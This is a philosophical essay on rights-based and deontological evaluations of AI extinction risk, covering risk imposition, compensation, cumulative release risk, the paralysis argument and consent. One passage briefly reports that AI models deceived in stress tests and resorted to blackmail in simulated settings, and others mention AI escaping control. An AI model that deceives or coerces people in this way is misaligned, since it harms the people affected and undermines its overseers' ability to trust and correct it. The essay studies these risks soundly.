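# Deontological and rights-based evaluations of AI risk reduction

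## Rights, duties and the kinds of AI risk reduction they judge

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Most arguments for reducing this risk rest on outcomes. Their proponents multiply the number of lives at stake, often including those of future generations, by how much a policy would change the odds of catastrophe. Many moral philosophers hold that outcomes alone do not settle what a person may do, because people have rights that others may not override for a larger total benefit. If people have such rights, a policy that saves many lives in expectation can still wrong someone, and it matters who creates the danger and whether the people who face it agreed to it.

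A simple case, Gamble, shows the difference. An AI company has careless rivals. If they finish a superhuman system first, there is a 20 percent chance that it kills everyone. The company works more carefully. If it races ahead, there is a 10 percent chance that its own system kills everyone, and if the system turns out to be safe, the rivals will abandon their projects and license it. The company can only race ahead or let the rivals finish first. In a world of 8.3 billion people, racing ahead lowers expected deaths from 1.66 billion to 830 million. The company has not asked anyone for permission to take this risk.

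The percentages in Gamble are fictional, but they are well within the range that AI researchers give. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers running from 0 to 70 percent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a lesser disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In May and June 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

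Some experts reject these fears altogether. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. If the sceptics are right, this does not affect whether the moral arguments are sound, but it does mean that no real company is in a position like that of the company in Gamble.

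### Outcomes and constraints

Consequentialists would tell the company to race ahead. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong only because of how good or bad its outcomes are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), consequentialists first specify which states of affairs are good, then call right whatever choice brings about more of that good. They disagree about what is good. Utilitarians count only welfare, which they define in different ways. Others also count a fair distribution of welfare, or even respect for rights, a position called "utilitarianism of rights".

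That position is easily mistaken for a rights-based one. Someone who wants as few rights violations as possible would count a killing by AI as a violation. Because racing ahead halves the expected number of violations, they would give the company the same advice as any other consequentialist.

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome. Their stock example is Transplant, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five who are dying. Nearly everyone thinks the surgeon may not. He is bound by a constraint, a limit on how one may treat a person that holds even when violating it would do more good or prevent more violations by others. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, add that constraints do not stem from special relationships, so the surgeon owes this restraint to a stranger as much as to a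 friend. They also note that deontologists disagree about whether constraints are absolute. Roman Catholic moral theologians have traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, while threshold deontologists permit violating a constraint when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe.

The people endangered in Gamble also benefit, since each person's chance of being killed by an AI system falls from 20 to 10 percent. In Transplant, the healthy patient dies and five other people benefit. Because of this difference, a deontologist who would never let the surgeon operate might accept the company's plan. Another might object that the company may not risk people's lives, however favourable the odds. Explaining their disagreement requires finer distinctions than the term "rights" provides.

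### Terms for describing a wrong

A person has a claim when she can demand something that someone else owes her. If Ben borrows 100 euros from Ana, he has a duty to repay her and she has a claim against him. If he gives the money to a famine charity instead, he may do more good, but Ana can complain in a way that a bystander cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the ability to explain this standing to complain as one of deontology's strengths. In Gamble, the question is whether each of 8.3 billion people has a claim against the company that it not risk her life.

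Infringing a right means acting against it, and violating a right means infringing it without sufficient justification. A driver who smashes through a farmer's gate to get a bleeding passenger to hospital infringes the farmer's property right. Most people would say that he does not violate it, though he ought to pay for the gate. If he smashes the gate to save five minutes on the way to lunch, he violates the right. A deontologist can therefore say that the company infringes people's rights while leaving open whether it acts wrongly. Even if the company is justified, it may owe those people something afterwards.

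Doing harm differs from allowing it. Someone who holds a baby's head under water until it drowns kills the baby, while someone who walks past a baby lying face down in a puddle lets it die. Both are terrible, but most deontologists think that the strictest duties concern what we do rather than what we allow. In Gamble, the company risks doing harm by racing ahead, because if the worst happens, its own system will have killed everyone. If it stands aside, it only allows its rivals to go on.

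The boundary is less clear than the baby example suggests. Some deontologists also consider it less serious than killing to enable another person's wrong, to redirect an existing threat towards fewer people, or to hasten a death that was about to happen anyway, as when a rescuer cuts the rope to a falling climber who is dragging him down. An AI company that believes its rivals will build the dangerous system regardless has an obvious interest in describing its own work in one of these ways. Critics of the whole distinction argue that failing to prevent an easily preventable death is as blameworthy as causing it, which makes Gamble much simpler for them to judge.

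Harm can also be intended or merely foreseen. Suppose one pilot bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill families nearby, and another bombs the families to break the enemy's morale. Many people judge the second attack to be worse even if the same number die. According to the traditional doctrine of double effect, one may never intend such a death, as an end or as a means, but good enough consequences can sometimes justify an act that only risks or foreseeably causes it. This is awkward for critics of AI companies, because the company in Gamble does not intend anyone's death, and a deontologist whose constraint covers only intended harm therefore has no absolute objection to its plan.

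### Why there should be constraints at all

Consequentialists have long asked why, if violating rights is bad, one may not commit a single violation to prevent many. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Gamble raises the same question, since the company would endanger people in order to stop its rivals from endangering them more. The usual reply is that the duty not to violate rights is personal to each agent, so I may not use John against his will even to stop several others from using people in the same way. This reply describes how a constraint works but doesn't give a sceptic a reason to accept one.

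Robert Nozick's answer, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the separateness of persons. Someone can sensibly accept a painful operation now for the sake of healthy years later, because the same person bears the burden and enjoys the benefit. People who sacrifice one person for the good of others reason as if society were a single patient. But no larger being benefits when one person loses her life so that others can keep theirs. The argument can prove too much. If nobody may add up wrongs across people because no one suffers the sum, then it seems nobody may add up harms either, and five deaths are no worse than one. Few deontologists accept that. The argument is also weaker in Gamble, because most people who bear the burden also receive the benefit. It remains strong for exceptions, such as a ninety-year-old who would probably have died before the rivals finished and who gains almost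 nothing from the company's haste.

Immanuel Kant held, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), that one must never treat people merely as means. This would explain why the surgeon in Transplant may not operate, though most people think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one. The surgeon needs the patient's body, whereas the bystander would save the five even if the side track were empty. A company that secretly released a dangerous model in one town to study the injuries would be using the townspeople as the surgeon uses his patient. In Gamble, the company doesn't use anyone this way, because nobody's death helps it do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who rely only on the right against being used must use consequentialist norms to explain why other killings are wrong. By those norms the company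 in Gamble should go ahead, so a Kantian who objects needs a broader principle, perhaps one about what people could agree to.

T. M. Scanlon grounds constraints in what people can justify to one another. On his view, contractualism, an act is wrong if someone affected by it could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Suppose a village could save each household a small fee by dumping its waste beside one family's well. The family can reject a principle that allows this, because its objection is far weightier than any single household's objection to paying the fee. In Gamble, anyone could object to a principle that lets companies risk her life without asking her. The company would reply that she would face worse odds under a principle that forbids this. Contractualists disagree about how to compare such objections, particularly whether to assess them before or after the outcome is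 known. Appeals to agreement also don't always lead to constraints. The economist John Harsanyi argued that parties to a social contract would choose utilitarianism.

### What people might do about the risk

Gamble combines into one decision what many people decide separately in practice. The main decision-makers are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His complaint has the form of a claim. It concerns what the companies are doing to other people, and it would still stand even if the bet had positive expected value.

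Technical safety research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, or to find out when they do not. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, have seen models deceive in stress tests and resort to blackmail in simulated settings, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Such work coerces nobody, but its moral standing is less clear when it takes place inside a frontier developer and helps the company build its next system.

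A person or a company can also stay out of the race. Coxon left, but his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, has stayed even though he puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Consequentialists would ask which of the two reduces the risk more. If building these systems is wrong, a deontologist will also ask whether Hubinger is complicit, meaning responsible for a wrong he helps others commit.

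States can regulate AI development, slow it or ban it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a statement in which employees asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. A government that enforced such a delay would be coercing companies in order to prevent a harm that might never happen.

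Force without any common authority behind it is at the far end, such as sabotage by a private group or an attack by one state on another's data centres. This category also includes what some writers call a pivotal act, a single act, usually carried out with the help of advanced AI, that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2023 that countries which exceed limits on computing power should face air strikes on their data centres. His proposal is near the border between this category and state regulation.

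### Refraining from a risk and preventing one

"Risk reduction" in this list covers both refraining from creating a risk, as a developer does by scrapping a dangerous project, and preventing a risk that others would create, as a safety researcher, a regulator or a saboteur does. Suppose a company drops a project with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, while a charity funds research that lowers the same kind of risk from someone else's project by one percentage point. If nothing else differs, consequentialists will value the two equally. Many deontologists will say that the company did no more than it owed to everyone, while the charity gave people a benefit they may have had no right to demand. If the charity had spent the money on a concert hall instead, people could have called the choice frivolous, but it is harder to see how it would have wronged them.

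A company that stops building AI rarely violates anyone's rights, whereas preventing others from building it often requires threats, confiscation or violence. So a deontologist can be stricter than a consequentialist both about creating the risk and about how to stop the people who create it.

A duty to prevent deaths can be weaker than the duty not to kill and still be a duty. A participant in the online discussion *Existential risk for non-consequentialists* made this point in reply to another, who had claimed that anyone who distinguishes murder from failing to prevent a death has no moral reason to act when an asteroid is about to kill everyone. A third participant suspected that non-consequentialist views offer little guidance on altruism, because so many of their rules are prohibitions. But prohibitions apply directly to AI developers, since AI, unlike an asteroid, is something people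 build.

Gamble falls on both sides of the line because the company would create a 10 percent risk and remove a 20 percent one by the same act. A deontologist has to settle whether merely exposing people to a risk of death infringes any of their rights before asking whether removing the larger risk can justify creating the smaller one.

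## When exposing people to a risk wrongs them

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the neighbour never finds out. If people have a right only against actual harm, the man has wronged nobody. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, finds that hard to believe, since a bystander could rightly have used force to stop him and a court could rightly punish him. So it seems people must also have a right that others not risk harming them. But making toast carries a tiny risk of starting a fire that kills the neighbour. If every risk infringes a right, and nobody may ever infringe one, then nobody may make toast or drive.

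A theory of risk should be trusted about AI only if it condemns playing Russian roulette on another person and allows the small risk of using a toaster. AI development resembles both cases. Its developers have a legitimate purpose, as the man making toast does, but the AI researchers' mean estimate of the risk is 16.2 percent, about the chance that a six-chambered revolver with one bullet fires.

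### A right that others may sometimes infringe

In a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* on prohibition, compensation and risk, Nozick (1974), who regarded rights as nearly absolute, found it difficult to see how a theory of natural rights could handle risk. A society could allow risky acts and require compensation for any harm, or it could ban risky acts altogether. According to a summary from Stockholm University, neither solution is entirely satisfactory. The first would let a rich man play Russian roulette on his neighbours as long as he paid for any harm, and the second would make ordinary life impossible.

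Nozick suggested that roulette differs from mining, driving or running trains because it has no value for society and isn't a normal part of people's lives. Smith doubts this, because making toast wouldn't become as bad as roulette if few people owned toasters, and a society that made roulette a tradition would still wrong its victims. By the same reasoning, AI companies don't gain a right to endanger people just because everyone is used to their products.

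Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. Zimmerman (2006) reports in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* that she claimed turning on the stove was permissible but that she ought not to have caused the death. Zimmerman argues that only the first claim is true. Their underlying disagreement is about whether the rightness of a risky act depends on what happens or on what the agent had reason to expect.

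The first nuclear test shows why the answer matters. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) recounts that three of them studied the possibility and concluded that it was very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. We now know that ignition was impossible, so the physicists exposed nobody to that danger if we judge risk by the facts. But if we judge it by the evidence they had at the time, they put everyone on Earth at risk.

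According to a review on Jotwell, a website for legal scholars, the philosopher John Oberdiek holds that risk depends on the evidence, judged from the standpoint of a reasonable person who has taken due care to investigate. Nobody deciding whether to release an AI system can know the outcome in advance, so only a standard of this kind can guide the decision. Under this standard, a company also can't make a release less risky by declining to test the system.

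In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) defends the claim that Nozick found troublesome, that everyone has a right against others imposing any risk of harm on them. McCarthy denies that rights are absolute, so his view doesn't forbid everyday life. A person may infringe a right for a good enough reason, as the driver does by smashing the farmer's gate. Following Thomson, McCarthy requires that the resulting good sufficiently outweigh the burden on the right-holder.

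He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. A 10 percent chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a 1 percent chance of a hundred-unit harm, or a one-unit harm for certain. A greater burden needs a stronger justification. A country drive needs very little, while speeding needs a reason such as having a critically injured passenger. No ordinary benefit justifies exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

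On this view, releasing an AI system with any chance of causing extinction infringes the rights of all 8.3 billion people. The company in Gamble could still defend itself easily because it lowers almost everyone's risk, but a company with no dangerous rivals would not have this defense. If its system has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, it burdens each person as much as a guaranteed harm one-hundredth as bad as death. McCarthy thinks the good must probably be much greater than the burden to justify imposing it. A cure for several common fatal diseases might qualify, but a better office assistant would not.

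### Cut-offs and discounts

Absolutists can't use McCarthy's solution, because they hold that no benefit justifies breaking certain constraints, such as the one against killing. Barrington (2023) describes their difficulty in *Absolutist AI*, a paper on training AI systems to obey absolute constraints. If the constraint covers only acts that are certain to kill, it permits terrible risks, but if it covers every act that might kill, it forbids driving to the supermarket. Discounting the constraint's weight by the probability of killing doesn't help, because absolutists in effect give the constraint infinite weight, and a billionth of an infinite weight is still infinite.

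Some philosophers therefore ignore any probability below a certain cut-off. MacAskill and Mogensen object to this in *The Paralysis Argument* (2019) with a case called Button. You are about to press a button that will bring you a modest benefit, and the chance that it kills someone is just below the cut-off. Then you learn that it would kill a million people, with the same probability. Surely you should reconsider, but the probability is still below the cut-off, so you would still ignore it. An AI company would make the same mistake if it dismissed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction because people accept similar odds when they drive.

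A cut-off also lets people avoid infringing rights by spreading a risk over more people. In an example of McCarthy's, a man wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people each face a 1 in a million risk. If the cut-off lies between these two figures, he infringes a right only if he uses the pond, even though using the river leads to 100,000 times as many expected deaths. AI developers resemble the man who uses the river, but they expose 8.3 billion people to risk.

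Barrington proposes multiplying first and rounding afterwards, so that a tiny chance of killing one person rounds to zero but the same chance of killing a billion does not. This handles Button but has a strange consequence. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. He has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. If the bullet is in the first chamber, shooting will kill Amber, but many other people will die if he doesn't shoot. If it is in any other chamber, shooting will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger. If Ronnie knew where the bullet was, shooting would be wrong in either case. But if he doesn't know, a 1 percent chance of killing one person rounds to zero, and enough lives depend on his shooting, then he should shoot. Barrington accepts this result and denies that it makes absolutists irrational.

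McCarthy avoids these problems by giving rights finite weight, but this means that even a small benefit can outweigh a right. In the toaster case, he must accept that someone's wish for toast instead of bread could outweigh another person's right, which Smith finds jarring. A large enough benefit can also justify a large risk. McCarthy allows that some burdens may be too great for any benefit to justify, but he doesn't say where they begin. Until that threshold is specified, an AI company that sincerely expects to end disease and poverty can use those benefits to justify large risks.

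### Risks of the same size

Discounting also makes it hard to explain why a small risk can be a serious wrong. In McCarthy's example, he goes for a drive every Sunday and imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives by the road. Suppose he instead got the same pleasure from aiming a revolver with one bullet and a million chambers at Jones and pulling the trigger. The risk and the benefit are the same, but most people would allow only the drive. McCarthy suggests that intention makes the difference, since the person firing the revolver means to impose the risk.

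Smith isn't persuaded. A man with a broken toaster might play this kind of roulette on his neighbour because someone offers to make him toast in return. He wants only the toast, but his act is hardly any better. Smith thinks roulette differs from making toast in how much explanation a death would need. If the neighbour died in a fire caused by toast, we would ask about faulty wiring or a gas leak. If a bullet killed him during roulette, nobody would need a special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. A risk is high in Smith's sense when harm would be one of the normal outcomes of an act, however improbable. He proposes that people have a right against such risks.

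Häggström argues that unless developers make sure that a superhuman AI system shares human values, it may well acquire different goals and pursue them at our expense. If he is right, a takeover would need no unusual explanation, like the bullet coming up. If engineers had a proven method of control, and disaster required several independent safeguards to fail, it would be more like the fire. On Smith's theory, it therefore matters whether anyone understands why a system should be safe, and a release can be wrong even if the developer estimates that the probability of disaster is low. The theory is less convincing when harm is probable but would still need an unusual explanation. Smith suggests that people might also have a right against risks that are high in the ordinary, probabilistic sense.

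On two other theories, whether a risk wrongs someone depends on more than the single act. Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starts from a right not to be put at risk by others. On his view, they may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but they all get to use the roads, and even people who never drive rely on ambulances and deliveries. The roulette player offers his neighbour no such benefit. An AI company would have to show that the people it endangers will get a fair share of its benefits. A farmer without electricity has little reason to believe she will get one, though her risk of dying is as great as anyone's and she endangers nobody at the company in return.

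Oberdiek holds that imposing a risk on someone affects her autonomy. If someone buries a landmine in a field, a woman who crosses the field unhurt has still lost a safe way through. Rowe, in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm*, argues against Oberdiek and others that a risk of harm isn't itself a harm. Even if it isn't, restricting someone's safe options might still infringe a right. This appeal to autonomy is less persuasive when the victim never learns of the danger and wouldn't have acted differently.

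### What is different about extinction

People can avoid landmines by taking another path, or the risks of flying by staying at home, but nobody can move away from a superhuman AI system that might kill everyone. Anyone who shares Oberdiek's concern should regard this risk as unusually serious because it leaves no safe option. People might still agree to bear it, but whether billions of them could do so is a separate problem.

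Compensation is also unavailable when the harm is extinction. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm 2016) discusses the proposal that people may infringe rights as long as they owe compensation. McCarthy thinks that those who impose risks should usually pay only if harm follows. For example, drivers would owe you damages only if they hit you. If you can count on full payment, he argues, the risk does not make your prospects worse. This is already doubtful when the harm is death, since the money goes to someone else. After extinction, there would be no one to pay compensation and no heirs to receive it.

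The alternative is to pay people in advance for bearing the risk. If everyone accepted 1,000 dollars for a 2 percent chance of dying, which is surely far too little, the total would be 8.3 trillion dollars. McCarthy also points out that payment in advance requires knowing the probability of harm, whereas payment after the harm does not. Nobody knows that probability for AI, and AI researchers' estimates range from so low that the companies would owe nothing to so high that no sum would be enough.

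Finally, an AI catastrophe would strike everyone at once. If the million people by the river face independent risks, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them dies and almost no chance that they all do. With AI, a one-in-a-million risk to each person would mean a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. McCarthy's method gives the same result in both cases because each person's risk is the same. This seems to overlook that when only a few people die, the survivors can stop the polluter and learn from what happened.

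### The taxi and the Faust parameter

Häggström asks his readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. In Altman's case, nobody knew the probability of disaster, far more was at stake, and he had asked hardly anyone for permission. Häggström thinks all these differences make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's.

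The lack of permission clearly counts against Altman. The larger stakes are less decisive, because the possible benefits are larger too. If one of the passengers were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the bridge, many people would tell the driver to jump. Uncertainty about the probability counts against Altman only if he has to show that the risk is small. Häggström says he does, which seems fair, since developers create the danger and are best placed to study it. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 without catastrophe. That is some evidence that the risk was low, but it doesn't prove that the decision was right, because imposing a risk can be wrong even if no harm results.

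No one can demand zero risk. Häggström wouldn't object to a 1 in 10^30 chance of extinction, which is far below the risk he takes whenever he crosses a street. A one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 expected deaths, which he takes very seriously. But he doesn't base his argument on that figure, because calculations that combine tiny probabilities with enormous stakes are notoriously unreliable.

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, said that he might accept a chance of existential catastrophe as high as 2 percent in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this limit his "Faust parameter". Häggström describes it somewhat differently, as the risk below which Aaronson would let AI development continue. Separately from this limit, Aaronson estimated the chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction, also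 at about 2 percent. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

Häggström declines to name his own limit, but says that it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double digits. The rights-based objection to a Faust parameter applies whatever number is chosen. Faust stakes his own soul in the legend, and Aaronson may likewise decide how much risk he would accept for the sake of knowledge, but his choice doesn't settle whether others may impose that risk on a neighbour who would rather live without the answers.

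### Small risks in a long series

Häggström warns against applying such a limit to one release at a time. If Altman may take a 2 percent risk with GPT-5, he may presumably do so again with GPT-6, and other companies may do the same with each new version of Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. Suppose each release has an independent 2 percent chance of killing everyone. The probability that humanity survives n releases is then 0.98^n, which is 82 percent after 10 releases. Extinction becomes more likely than survival with the 35th release, when the probability of survival falls to 49.3 percent. If the risk per release is 4 percent, this happens with the 17th.

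The risks are probably not independent, meaning that the safety of one system is some evidence about the safety of the next. If all the systems share a single possible flaw, so that either all of them are deadly or none is, the total risk stays at 2 percent however many there are. At the opposite extreme, where at most one of the 35 can be deadly, the total risk is 70 percent. Shared flaws are likely because companies use similar methods, and they would make the total risk lower than if the risks were independent. But a flaw that is harmless in a weak system may be deadly in a stronger one, so a series of safe releases gives only limited reassurance about the next one, and the risk per release may rise.

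Keeping the total risk at 2 percent over 35 independent releases would require a limit of about 1 in 1,700 for each. Barrington notices a similar problem for absolutists. If one may not kill someone, it shouldn't become permissible to perform a series of n acts that each have a 1/n chance of killing him. He suggests allowing an agent less risk once it has already taken some. This works for a single company, but when there are several, each can keep its own releases within the limit while everyone else is exposed to the combined risk. If people have a claim against that total, the companies must share one allowance, and a newcomer could wrong everyone with a release that would have been acceptable had it come first.

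### The paralysis argument

All this assumes that a constraint on causing harm can forbid dangerous AI without forbidding nearly everything else. MacAskill and Mogensen argue from six premises that it can't.

1. Almost anything a person does affects who will exist. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a few milliseconds can change which of 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. Whoever is born as a result goes on to affect others.
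2. These effects will include many deaths and many rescues, and the driver has no reason to expect more of one than of the other.
3. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, and stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit.
4. Reasons to benefit people are no stronger than reasons to let them benefit. If you could save one person with a vial of medicine, and someone else could save five with it, you should let the other person have it.
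5. When outcomes are uncertain, one should weigh these reasons by their probability.
6. Because civilisation may last so long, the effects nobody can foresee matter more than those one can.

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that, under the usual constraints against causing harm, the deaths a person will cause count for more than the lives she will save, so she should do as little as possible. They compare her to someone who gets a dollar for rolling a pair of enchanted dice, where a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. A believer in constraints would tell her not to roll, but every trip to the supermarket is much the same. MacAskill and Mogensen don't think people should actually do so little, so they conclude that something is wrong with the usual constraints.

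One reply is that effects nobody can foresee don't count. This requires a line between what people can and can't foresee, and MacAskill and Mogensen use Button to show that a fixed probability can't draw it. Another reply is that a driver isn't responsible for what other people later choose to do. They respond that an arms dealer shouldn't sell to a murderous dictator, even though the dictator will give the orders. A long and obscure chain of causes doesn't excuse the driver either. If you know that pressing the button on a stage magician's machine will leave someone in the front row dead, you kill that person by pressing it, even if the machine has millions of hidden parts.

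The children whose conception the driver affects will also cause accidents that kill people who would have existed anyway, so the argument survives even if, as some philosophers hold, one can't harm people who would never have existed otherwise. Others point out that staying still can also be a way of killing, as when an earthquake throws you on top of someone who suffocates unless you move. MacAskill and Mogensen are less confident in their answer to this objection. They suspect that such cases are unusual, and that if the argument doesn't require stillness, it requires something almost as bad. Smith's theory may not help either, because if it is normal for a trip to the supermarket to lead to someone's death eventually, his logic implies that at least one person faces a high risk in his sense.

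MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to escape paralysis by devoting one's life to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. Someone who does this aims at a benefit large enough to weigh against the unforeseeable harms, but she must accept a morality as demanding as the one consequentialists defend. An AI safety researcher might be able to accept those demands, but someone who only wants to do ordinary things, such as buying milk, would still face paralysis.

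A more promising reply is that a trip to the supermarket makes nobody's prospects worse. Each person is as likely to benefit from its distant effects as to suffer from them, so nobody has grounds to object. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an example from Frances Kamm. A town could buy an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone would be safer on average, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be impermissible for the town to use the ambulance.

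Their example refutes the idea that better odds for everyone always justify a risk, but not a narrower reply, because the town knows how its ambulance will kill people, whereas the driver can't connect her trip with any particular death. A believer in constraints can say that equal odds excuse the driver only because she knows so little. An AI developer knows much more, since it can describe how its system might escape control and whom it would then kill. Like the town, the company in Gamble makes almost everyone safer but foresees how people will die if the worst happens.

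## Whether humanity could consent to the risk

Neither the company in Gamble nor the town with the ambulance asks the people it endangers for their consent. By contrast, a surgeon whose operation carries a 5 percent chance of death must tell the patient so and let her refuse, even if he is certain that she needs it. Critics of AI companies hold them to the surgeon's standard, and their argument has two premises.

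1. Nobody may impose a grave risk of death on other people without their consent.
2. AI companies are imposing such a risk, and nobody outside the companies has consented to it.

If both premises are true, the companies wrong the people they endanger, whatever their intentions. The second premise has been familiar for years. In 2023, Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* complained that a handful of chief executives had decided for everyone else that such systems should exist.

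Philosophers have studied a similar problem in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change. If one country sprayed sulphate particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet, nobody on Earth could opt out of the results. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* examines what consent could mean in such a case, and most of the difficulties he identifies also arise with AI. One difference is that geoengineers would be responding to an existing danger, whereas an AI company without dangerous rivals creates a new one.

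### When nobody needs to ask

The first premise is too strong as it stands. Suppose a dam is about to burst, and each person in the valley has a 20 percent chance of drowning. An engineer can lower that chance to 10 percent by opening a sluice, but the water it releases may drown people who would otherwise have lived. She has only two minutes to act, so she opens it without asking anyone. Few people would say that she wrongs the villagers. The company in Gamble can offer the same defence, except that AI companies have had years to ask for consent. If the engineer had known about the dam for years, she would have to explain why she never asked the villagers.

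People may also lose their power to refuse. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that others may override a refusal of solar geoengineering when those refusing are the main contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis. By the same reasoning, the careless rivals in Gamble can hardly object that the company endangers them without their permission. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the billions of people who aren't building AI.

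A more defensible premise is that nobody may impose a grave risk on people without their consent unless doing so protects them from a greater danger and there is no time to ask. A company that imposes such a risk when it has no dangerous rivals clearly breaks this rule. The company in Gamble also breaks the rule if it has time to ask, which raises the question of what it should do if some people say no.

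### A veto for everyone

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the consent requirement in medicine gives a veto to a single person who is not an expert. This works because refusing an operation mostly affects the patient. If an AI company needed permission from all 8.3 billion people, and all but one in a million agreed, 8,300 people would still refuse.

Häggström takes a dilemma from Hansson, the philosopher who thinks people may impose risks only within a fair social system. If everyone affected by an engineering project has a veto, large projects become impossible, and the technological progress that made societies rich stops. If people don't have a veto, they have no right to opt out, and Hansson thinks the procedure shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström concludes that informed consent, a notion from medicine, is a poor fit for projects that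 affect whole societies.

The first half of the dilemma is less damaging than it looks, because the premise concerns only grave risks. Railways and power stations never exposed every living person to a 5 percent chance of death, so a veto over risks of that size would have stopped very little past technology. Critics of the AI companies would be content for it to stop superhuman AI.

Gamble creates a harder problem for the veto. If one woman refuses and the company complies, its rivals finish first and everyone else's risk doubles. A passenger on a sinking ship may refuse to board the lifeboat, but she may not keep the others out of it. The AI company can't exempt her from the risk and proceed with the others, because its system endangers everybody or nobody. It has to override somebody's wishes, and a rule that requires each person's consent can't determine whose.

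Even if everyone agreed to the risk, their consent might not be valid. Wong points out that consent requires adequate information and a free choice, and doubts that geoengineers could meet either condition when the science is deeply uncertain and nobody can opt out. AI companies would have the same trouble. AI researchers disagree so widely about the danger that it is unclear what estimate of the risk a company should give people when asking for their consent.

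### Consent without asking

Using a company's AI products doesn't amount to consenting to the risk, though the company might claim that it does. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, 46 percent said that they used AI tools at least weekly, and 44 percent had used them minimally or not at all. The 44 percent have hardly consented to anything through use, and the weekly users haven't consented to the risk either. A neighbour who buys a loaf every morning from a baker with explosives in his cellar agrees to pay for bread but not to the explosives, which would still be there if she shopped elsewhere. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, warns that informed consent provides only limited justification, and consent inferred from a purchase surely provides even less.

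Many people also judge AI's effect on themselves differently from its effect on society. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 50 percent of Americans said AI was good for them personally, while 57 percent said it was bad for society (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). These figures add up to more than 100 percent, so some people must hold both opinions.

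A subtler version infers consent from the risks that people accept elsewhere. People who fly to a beach accept some chance of dying for the sake of a holiday, so perhaps they would accept a similar chance from AI in return for its benefits. Wong objects that this requires an objective way to compare the two risks, which isn't available when nobody knows the probabilities. The inference also assumes that people apply the same values in every part of their lives and never change them. And it gives experts the power to say what people have consented to without asking them.

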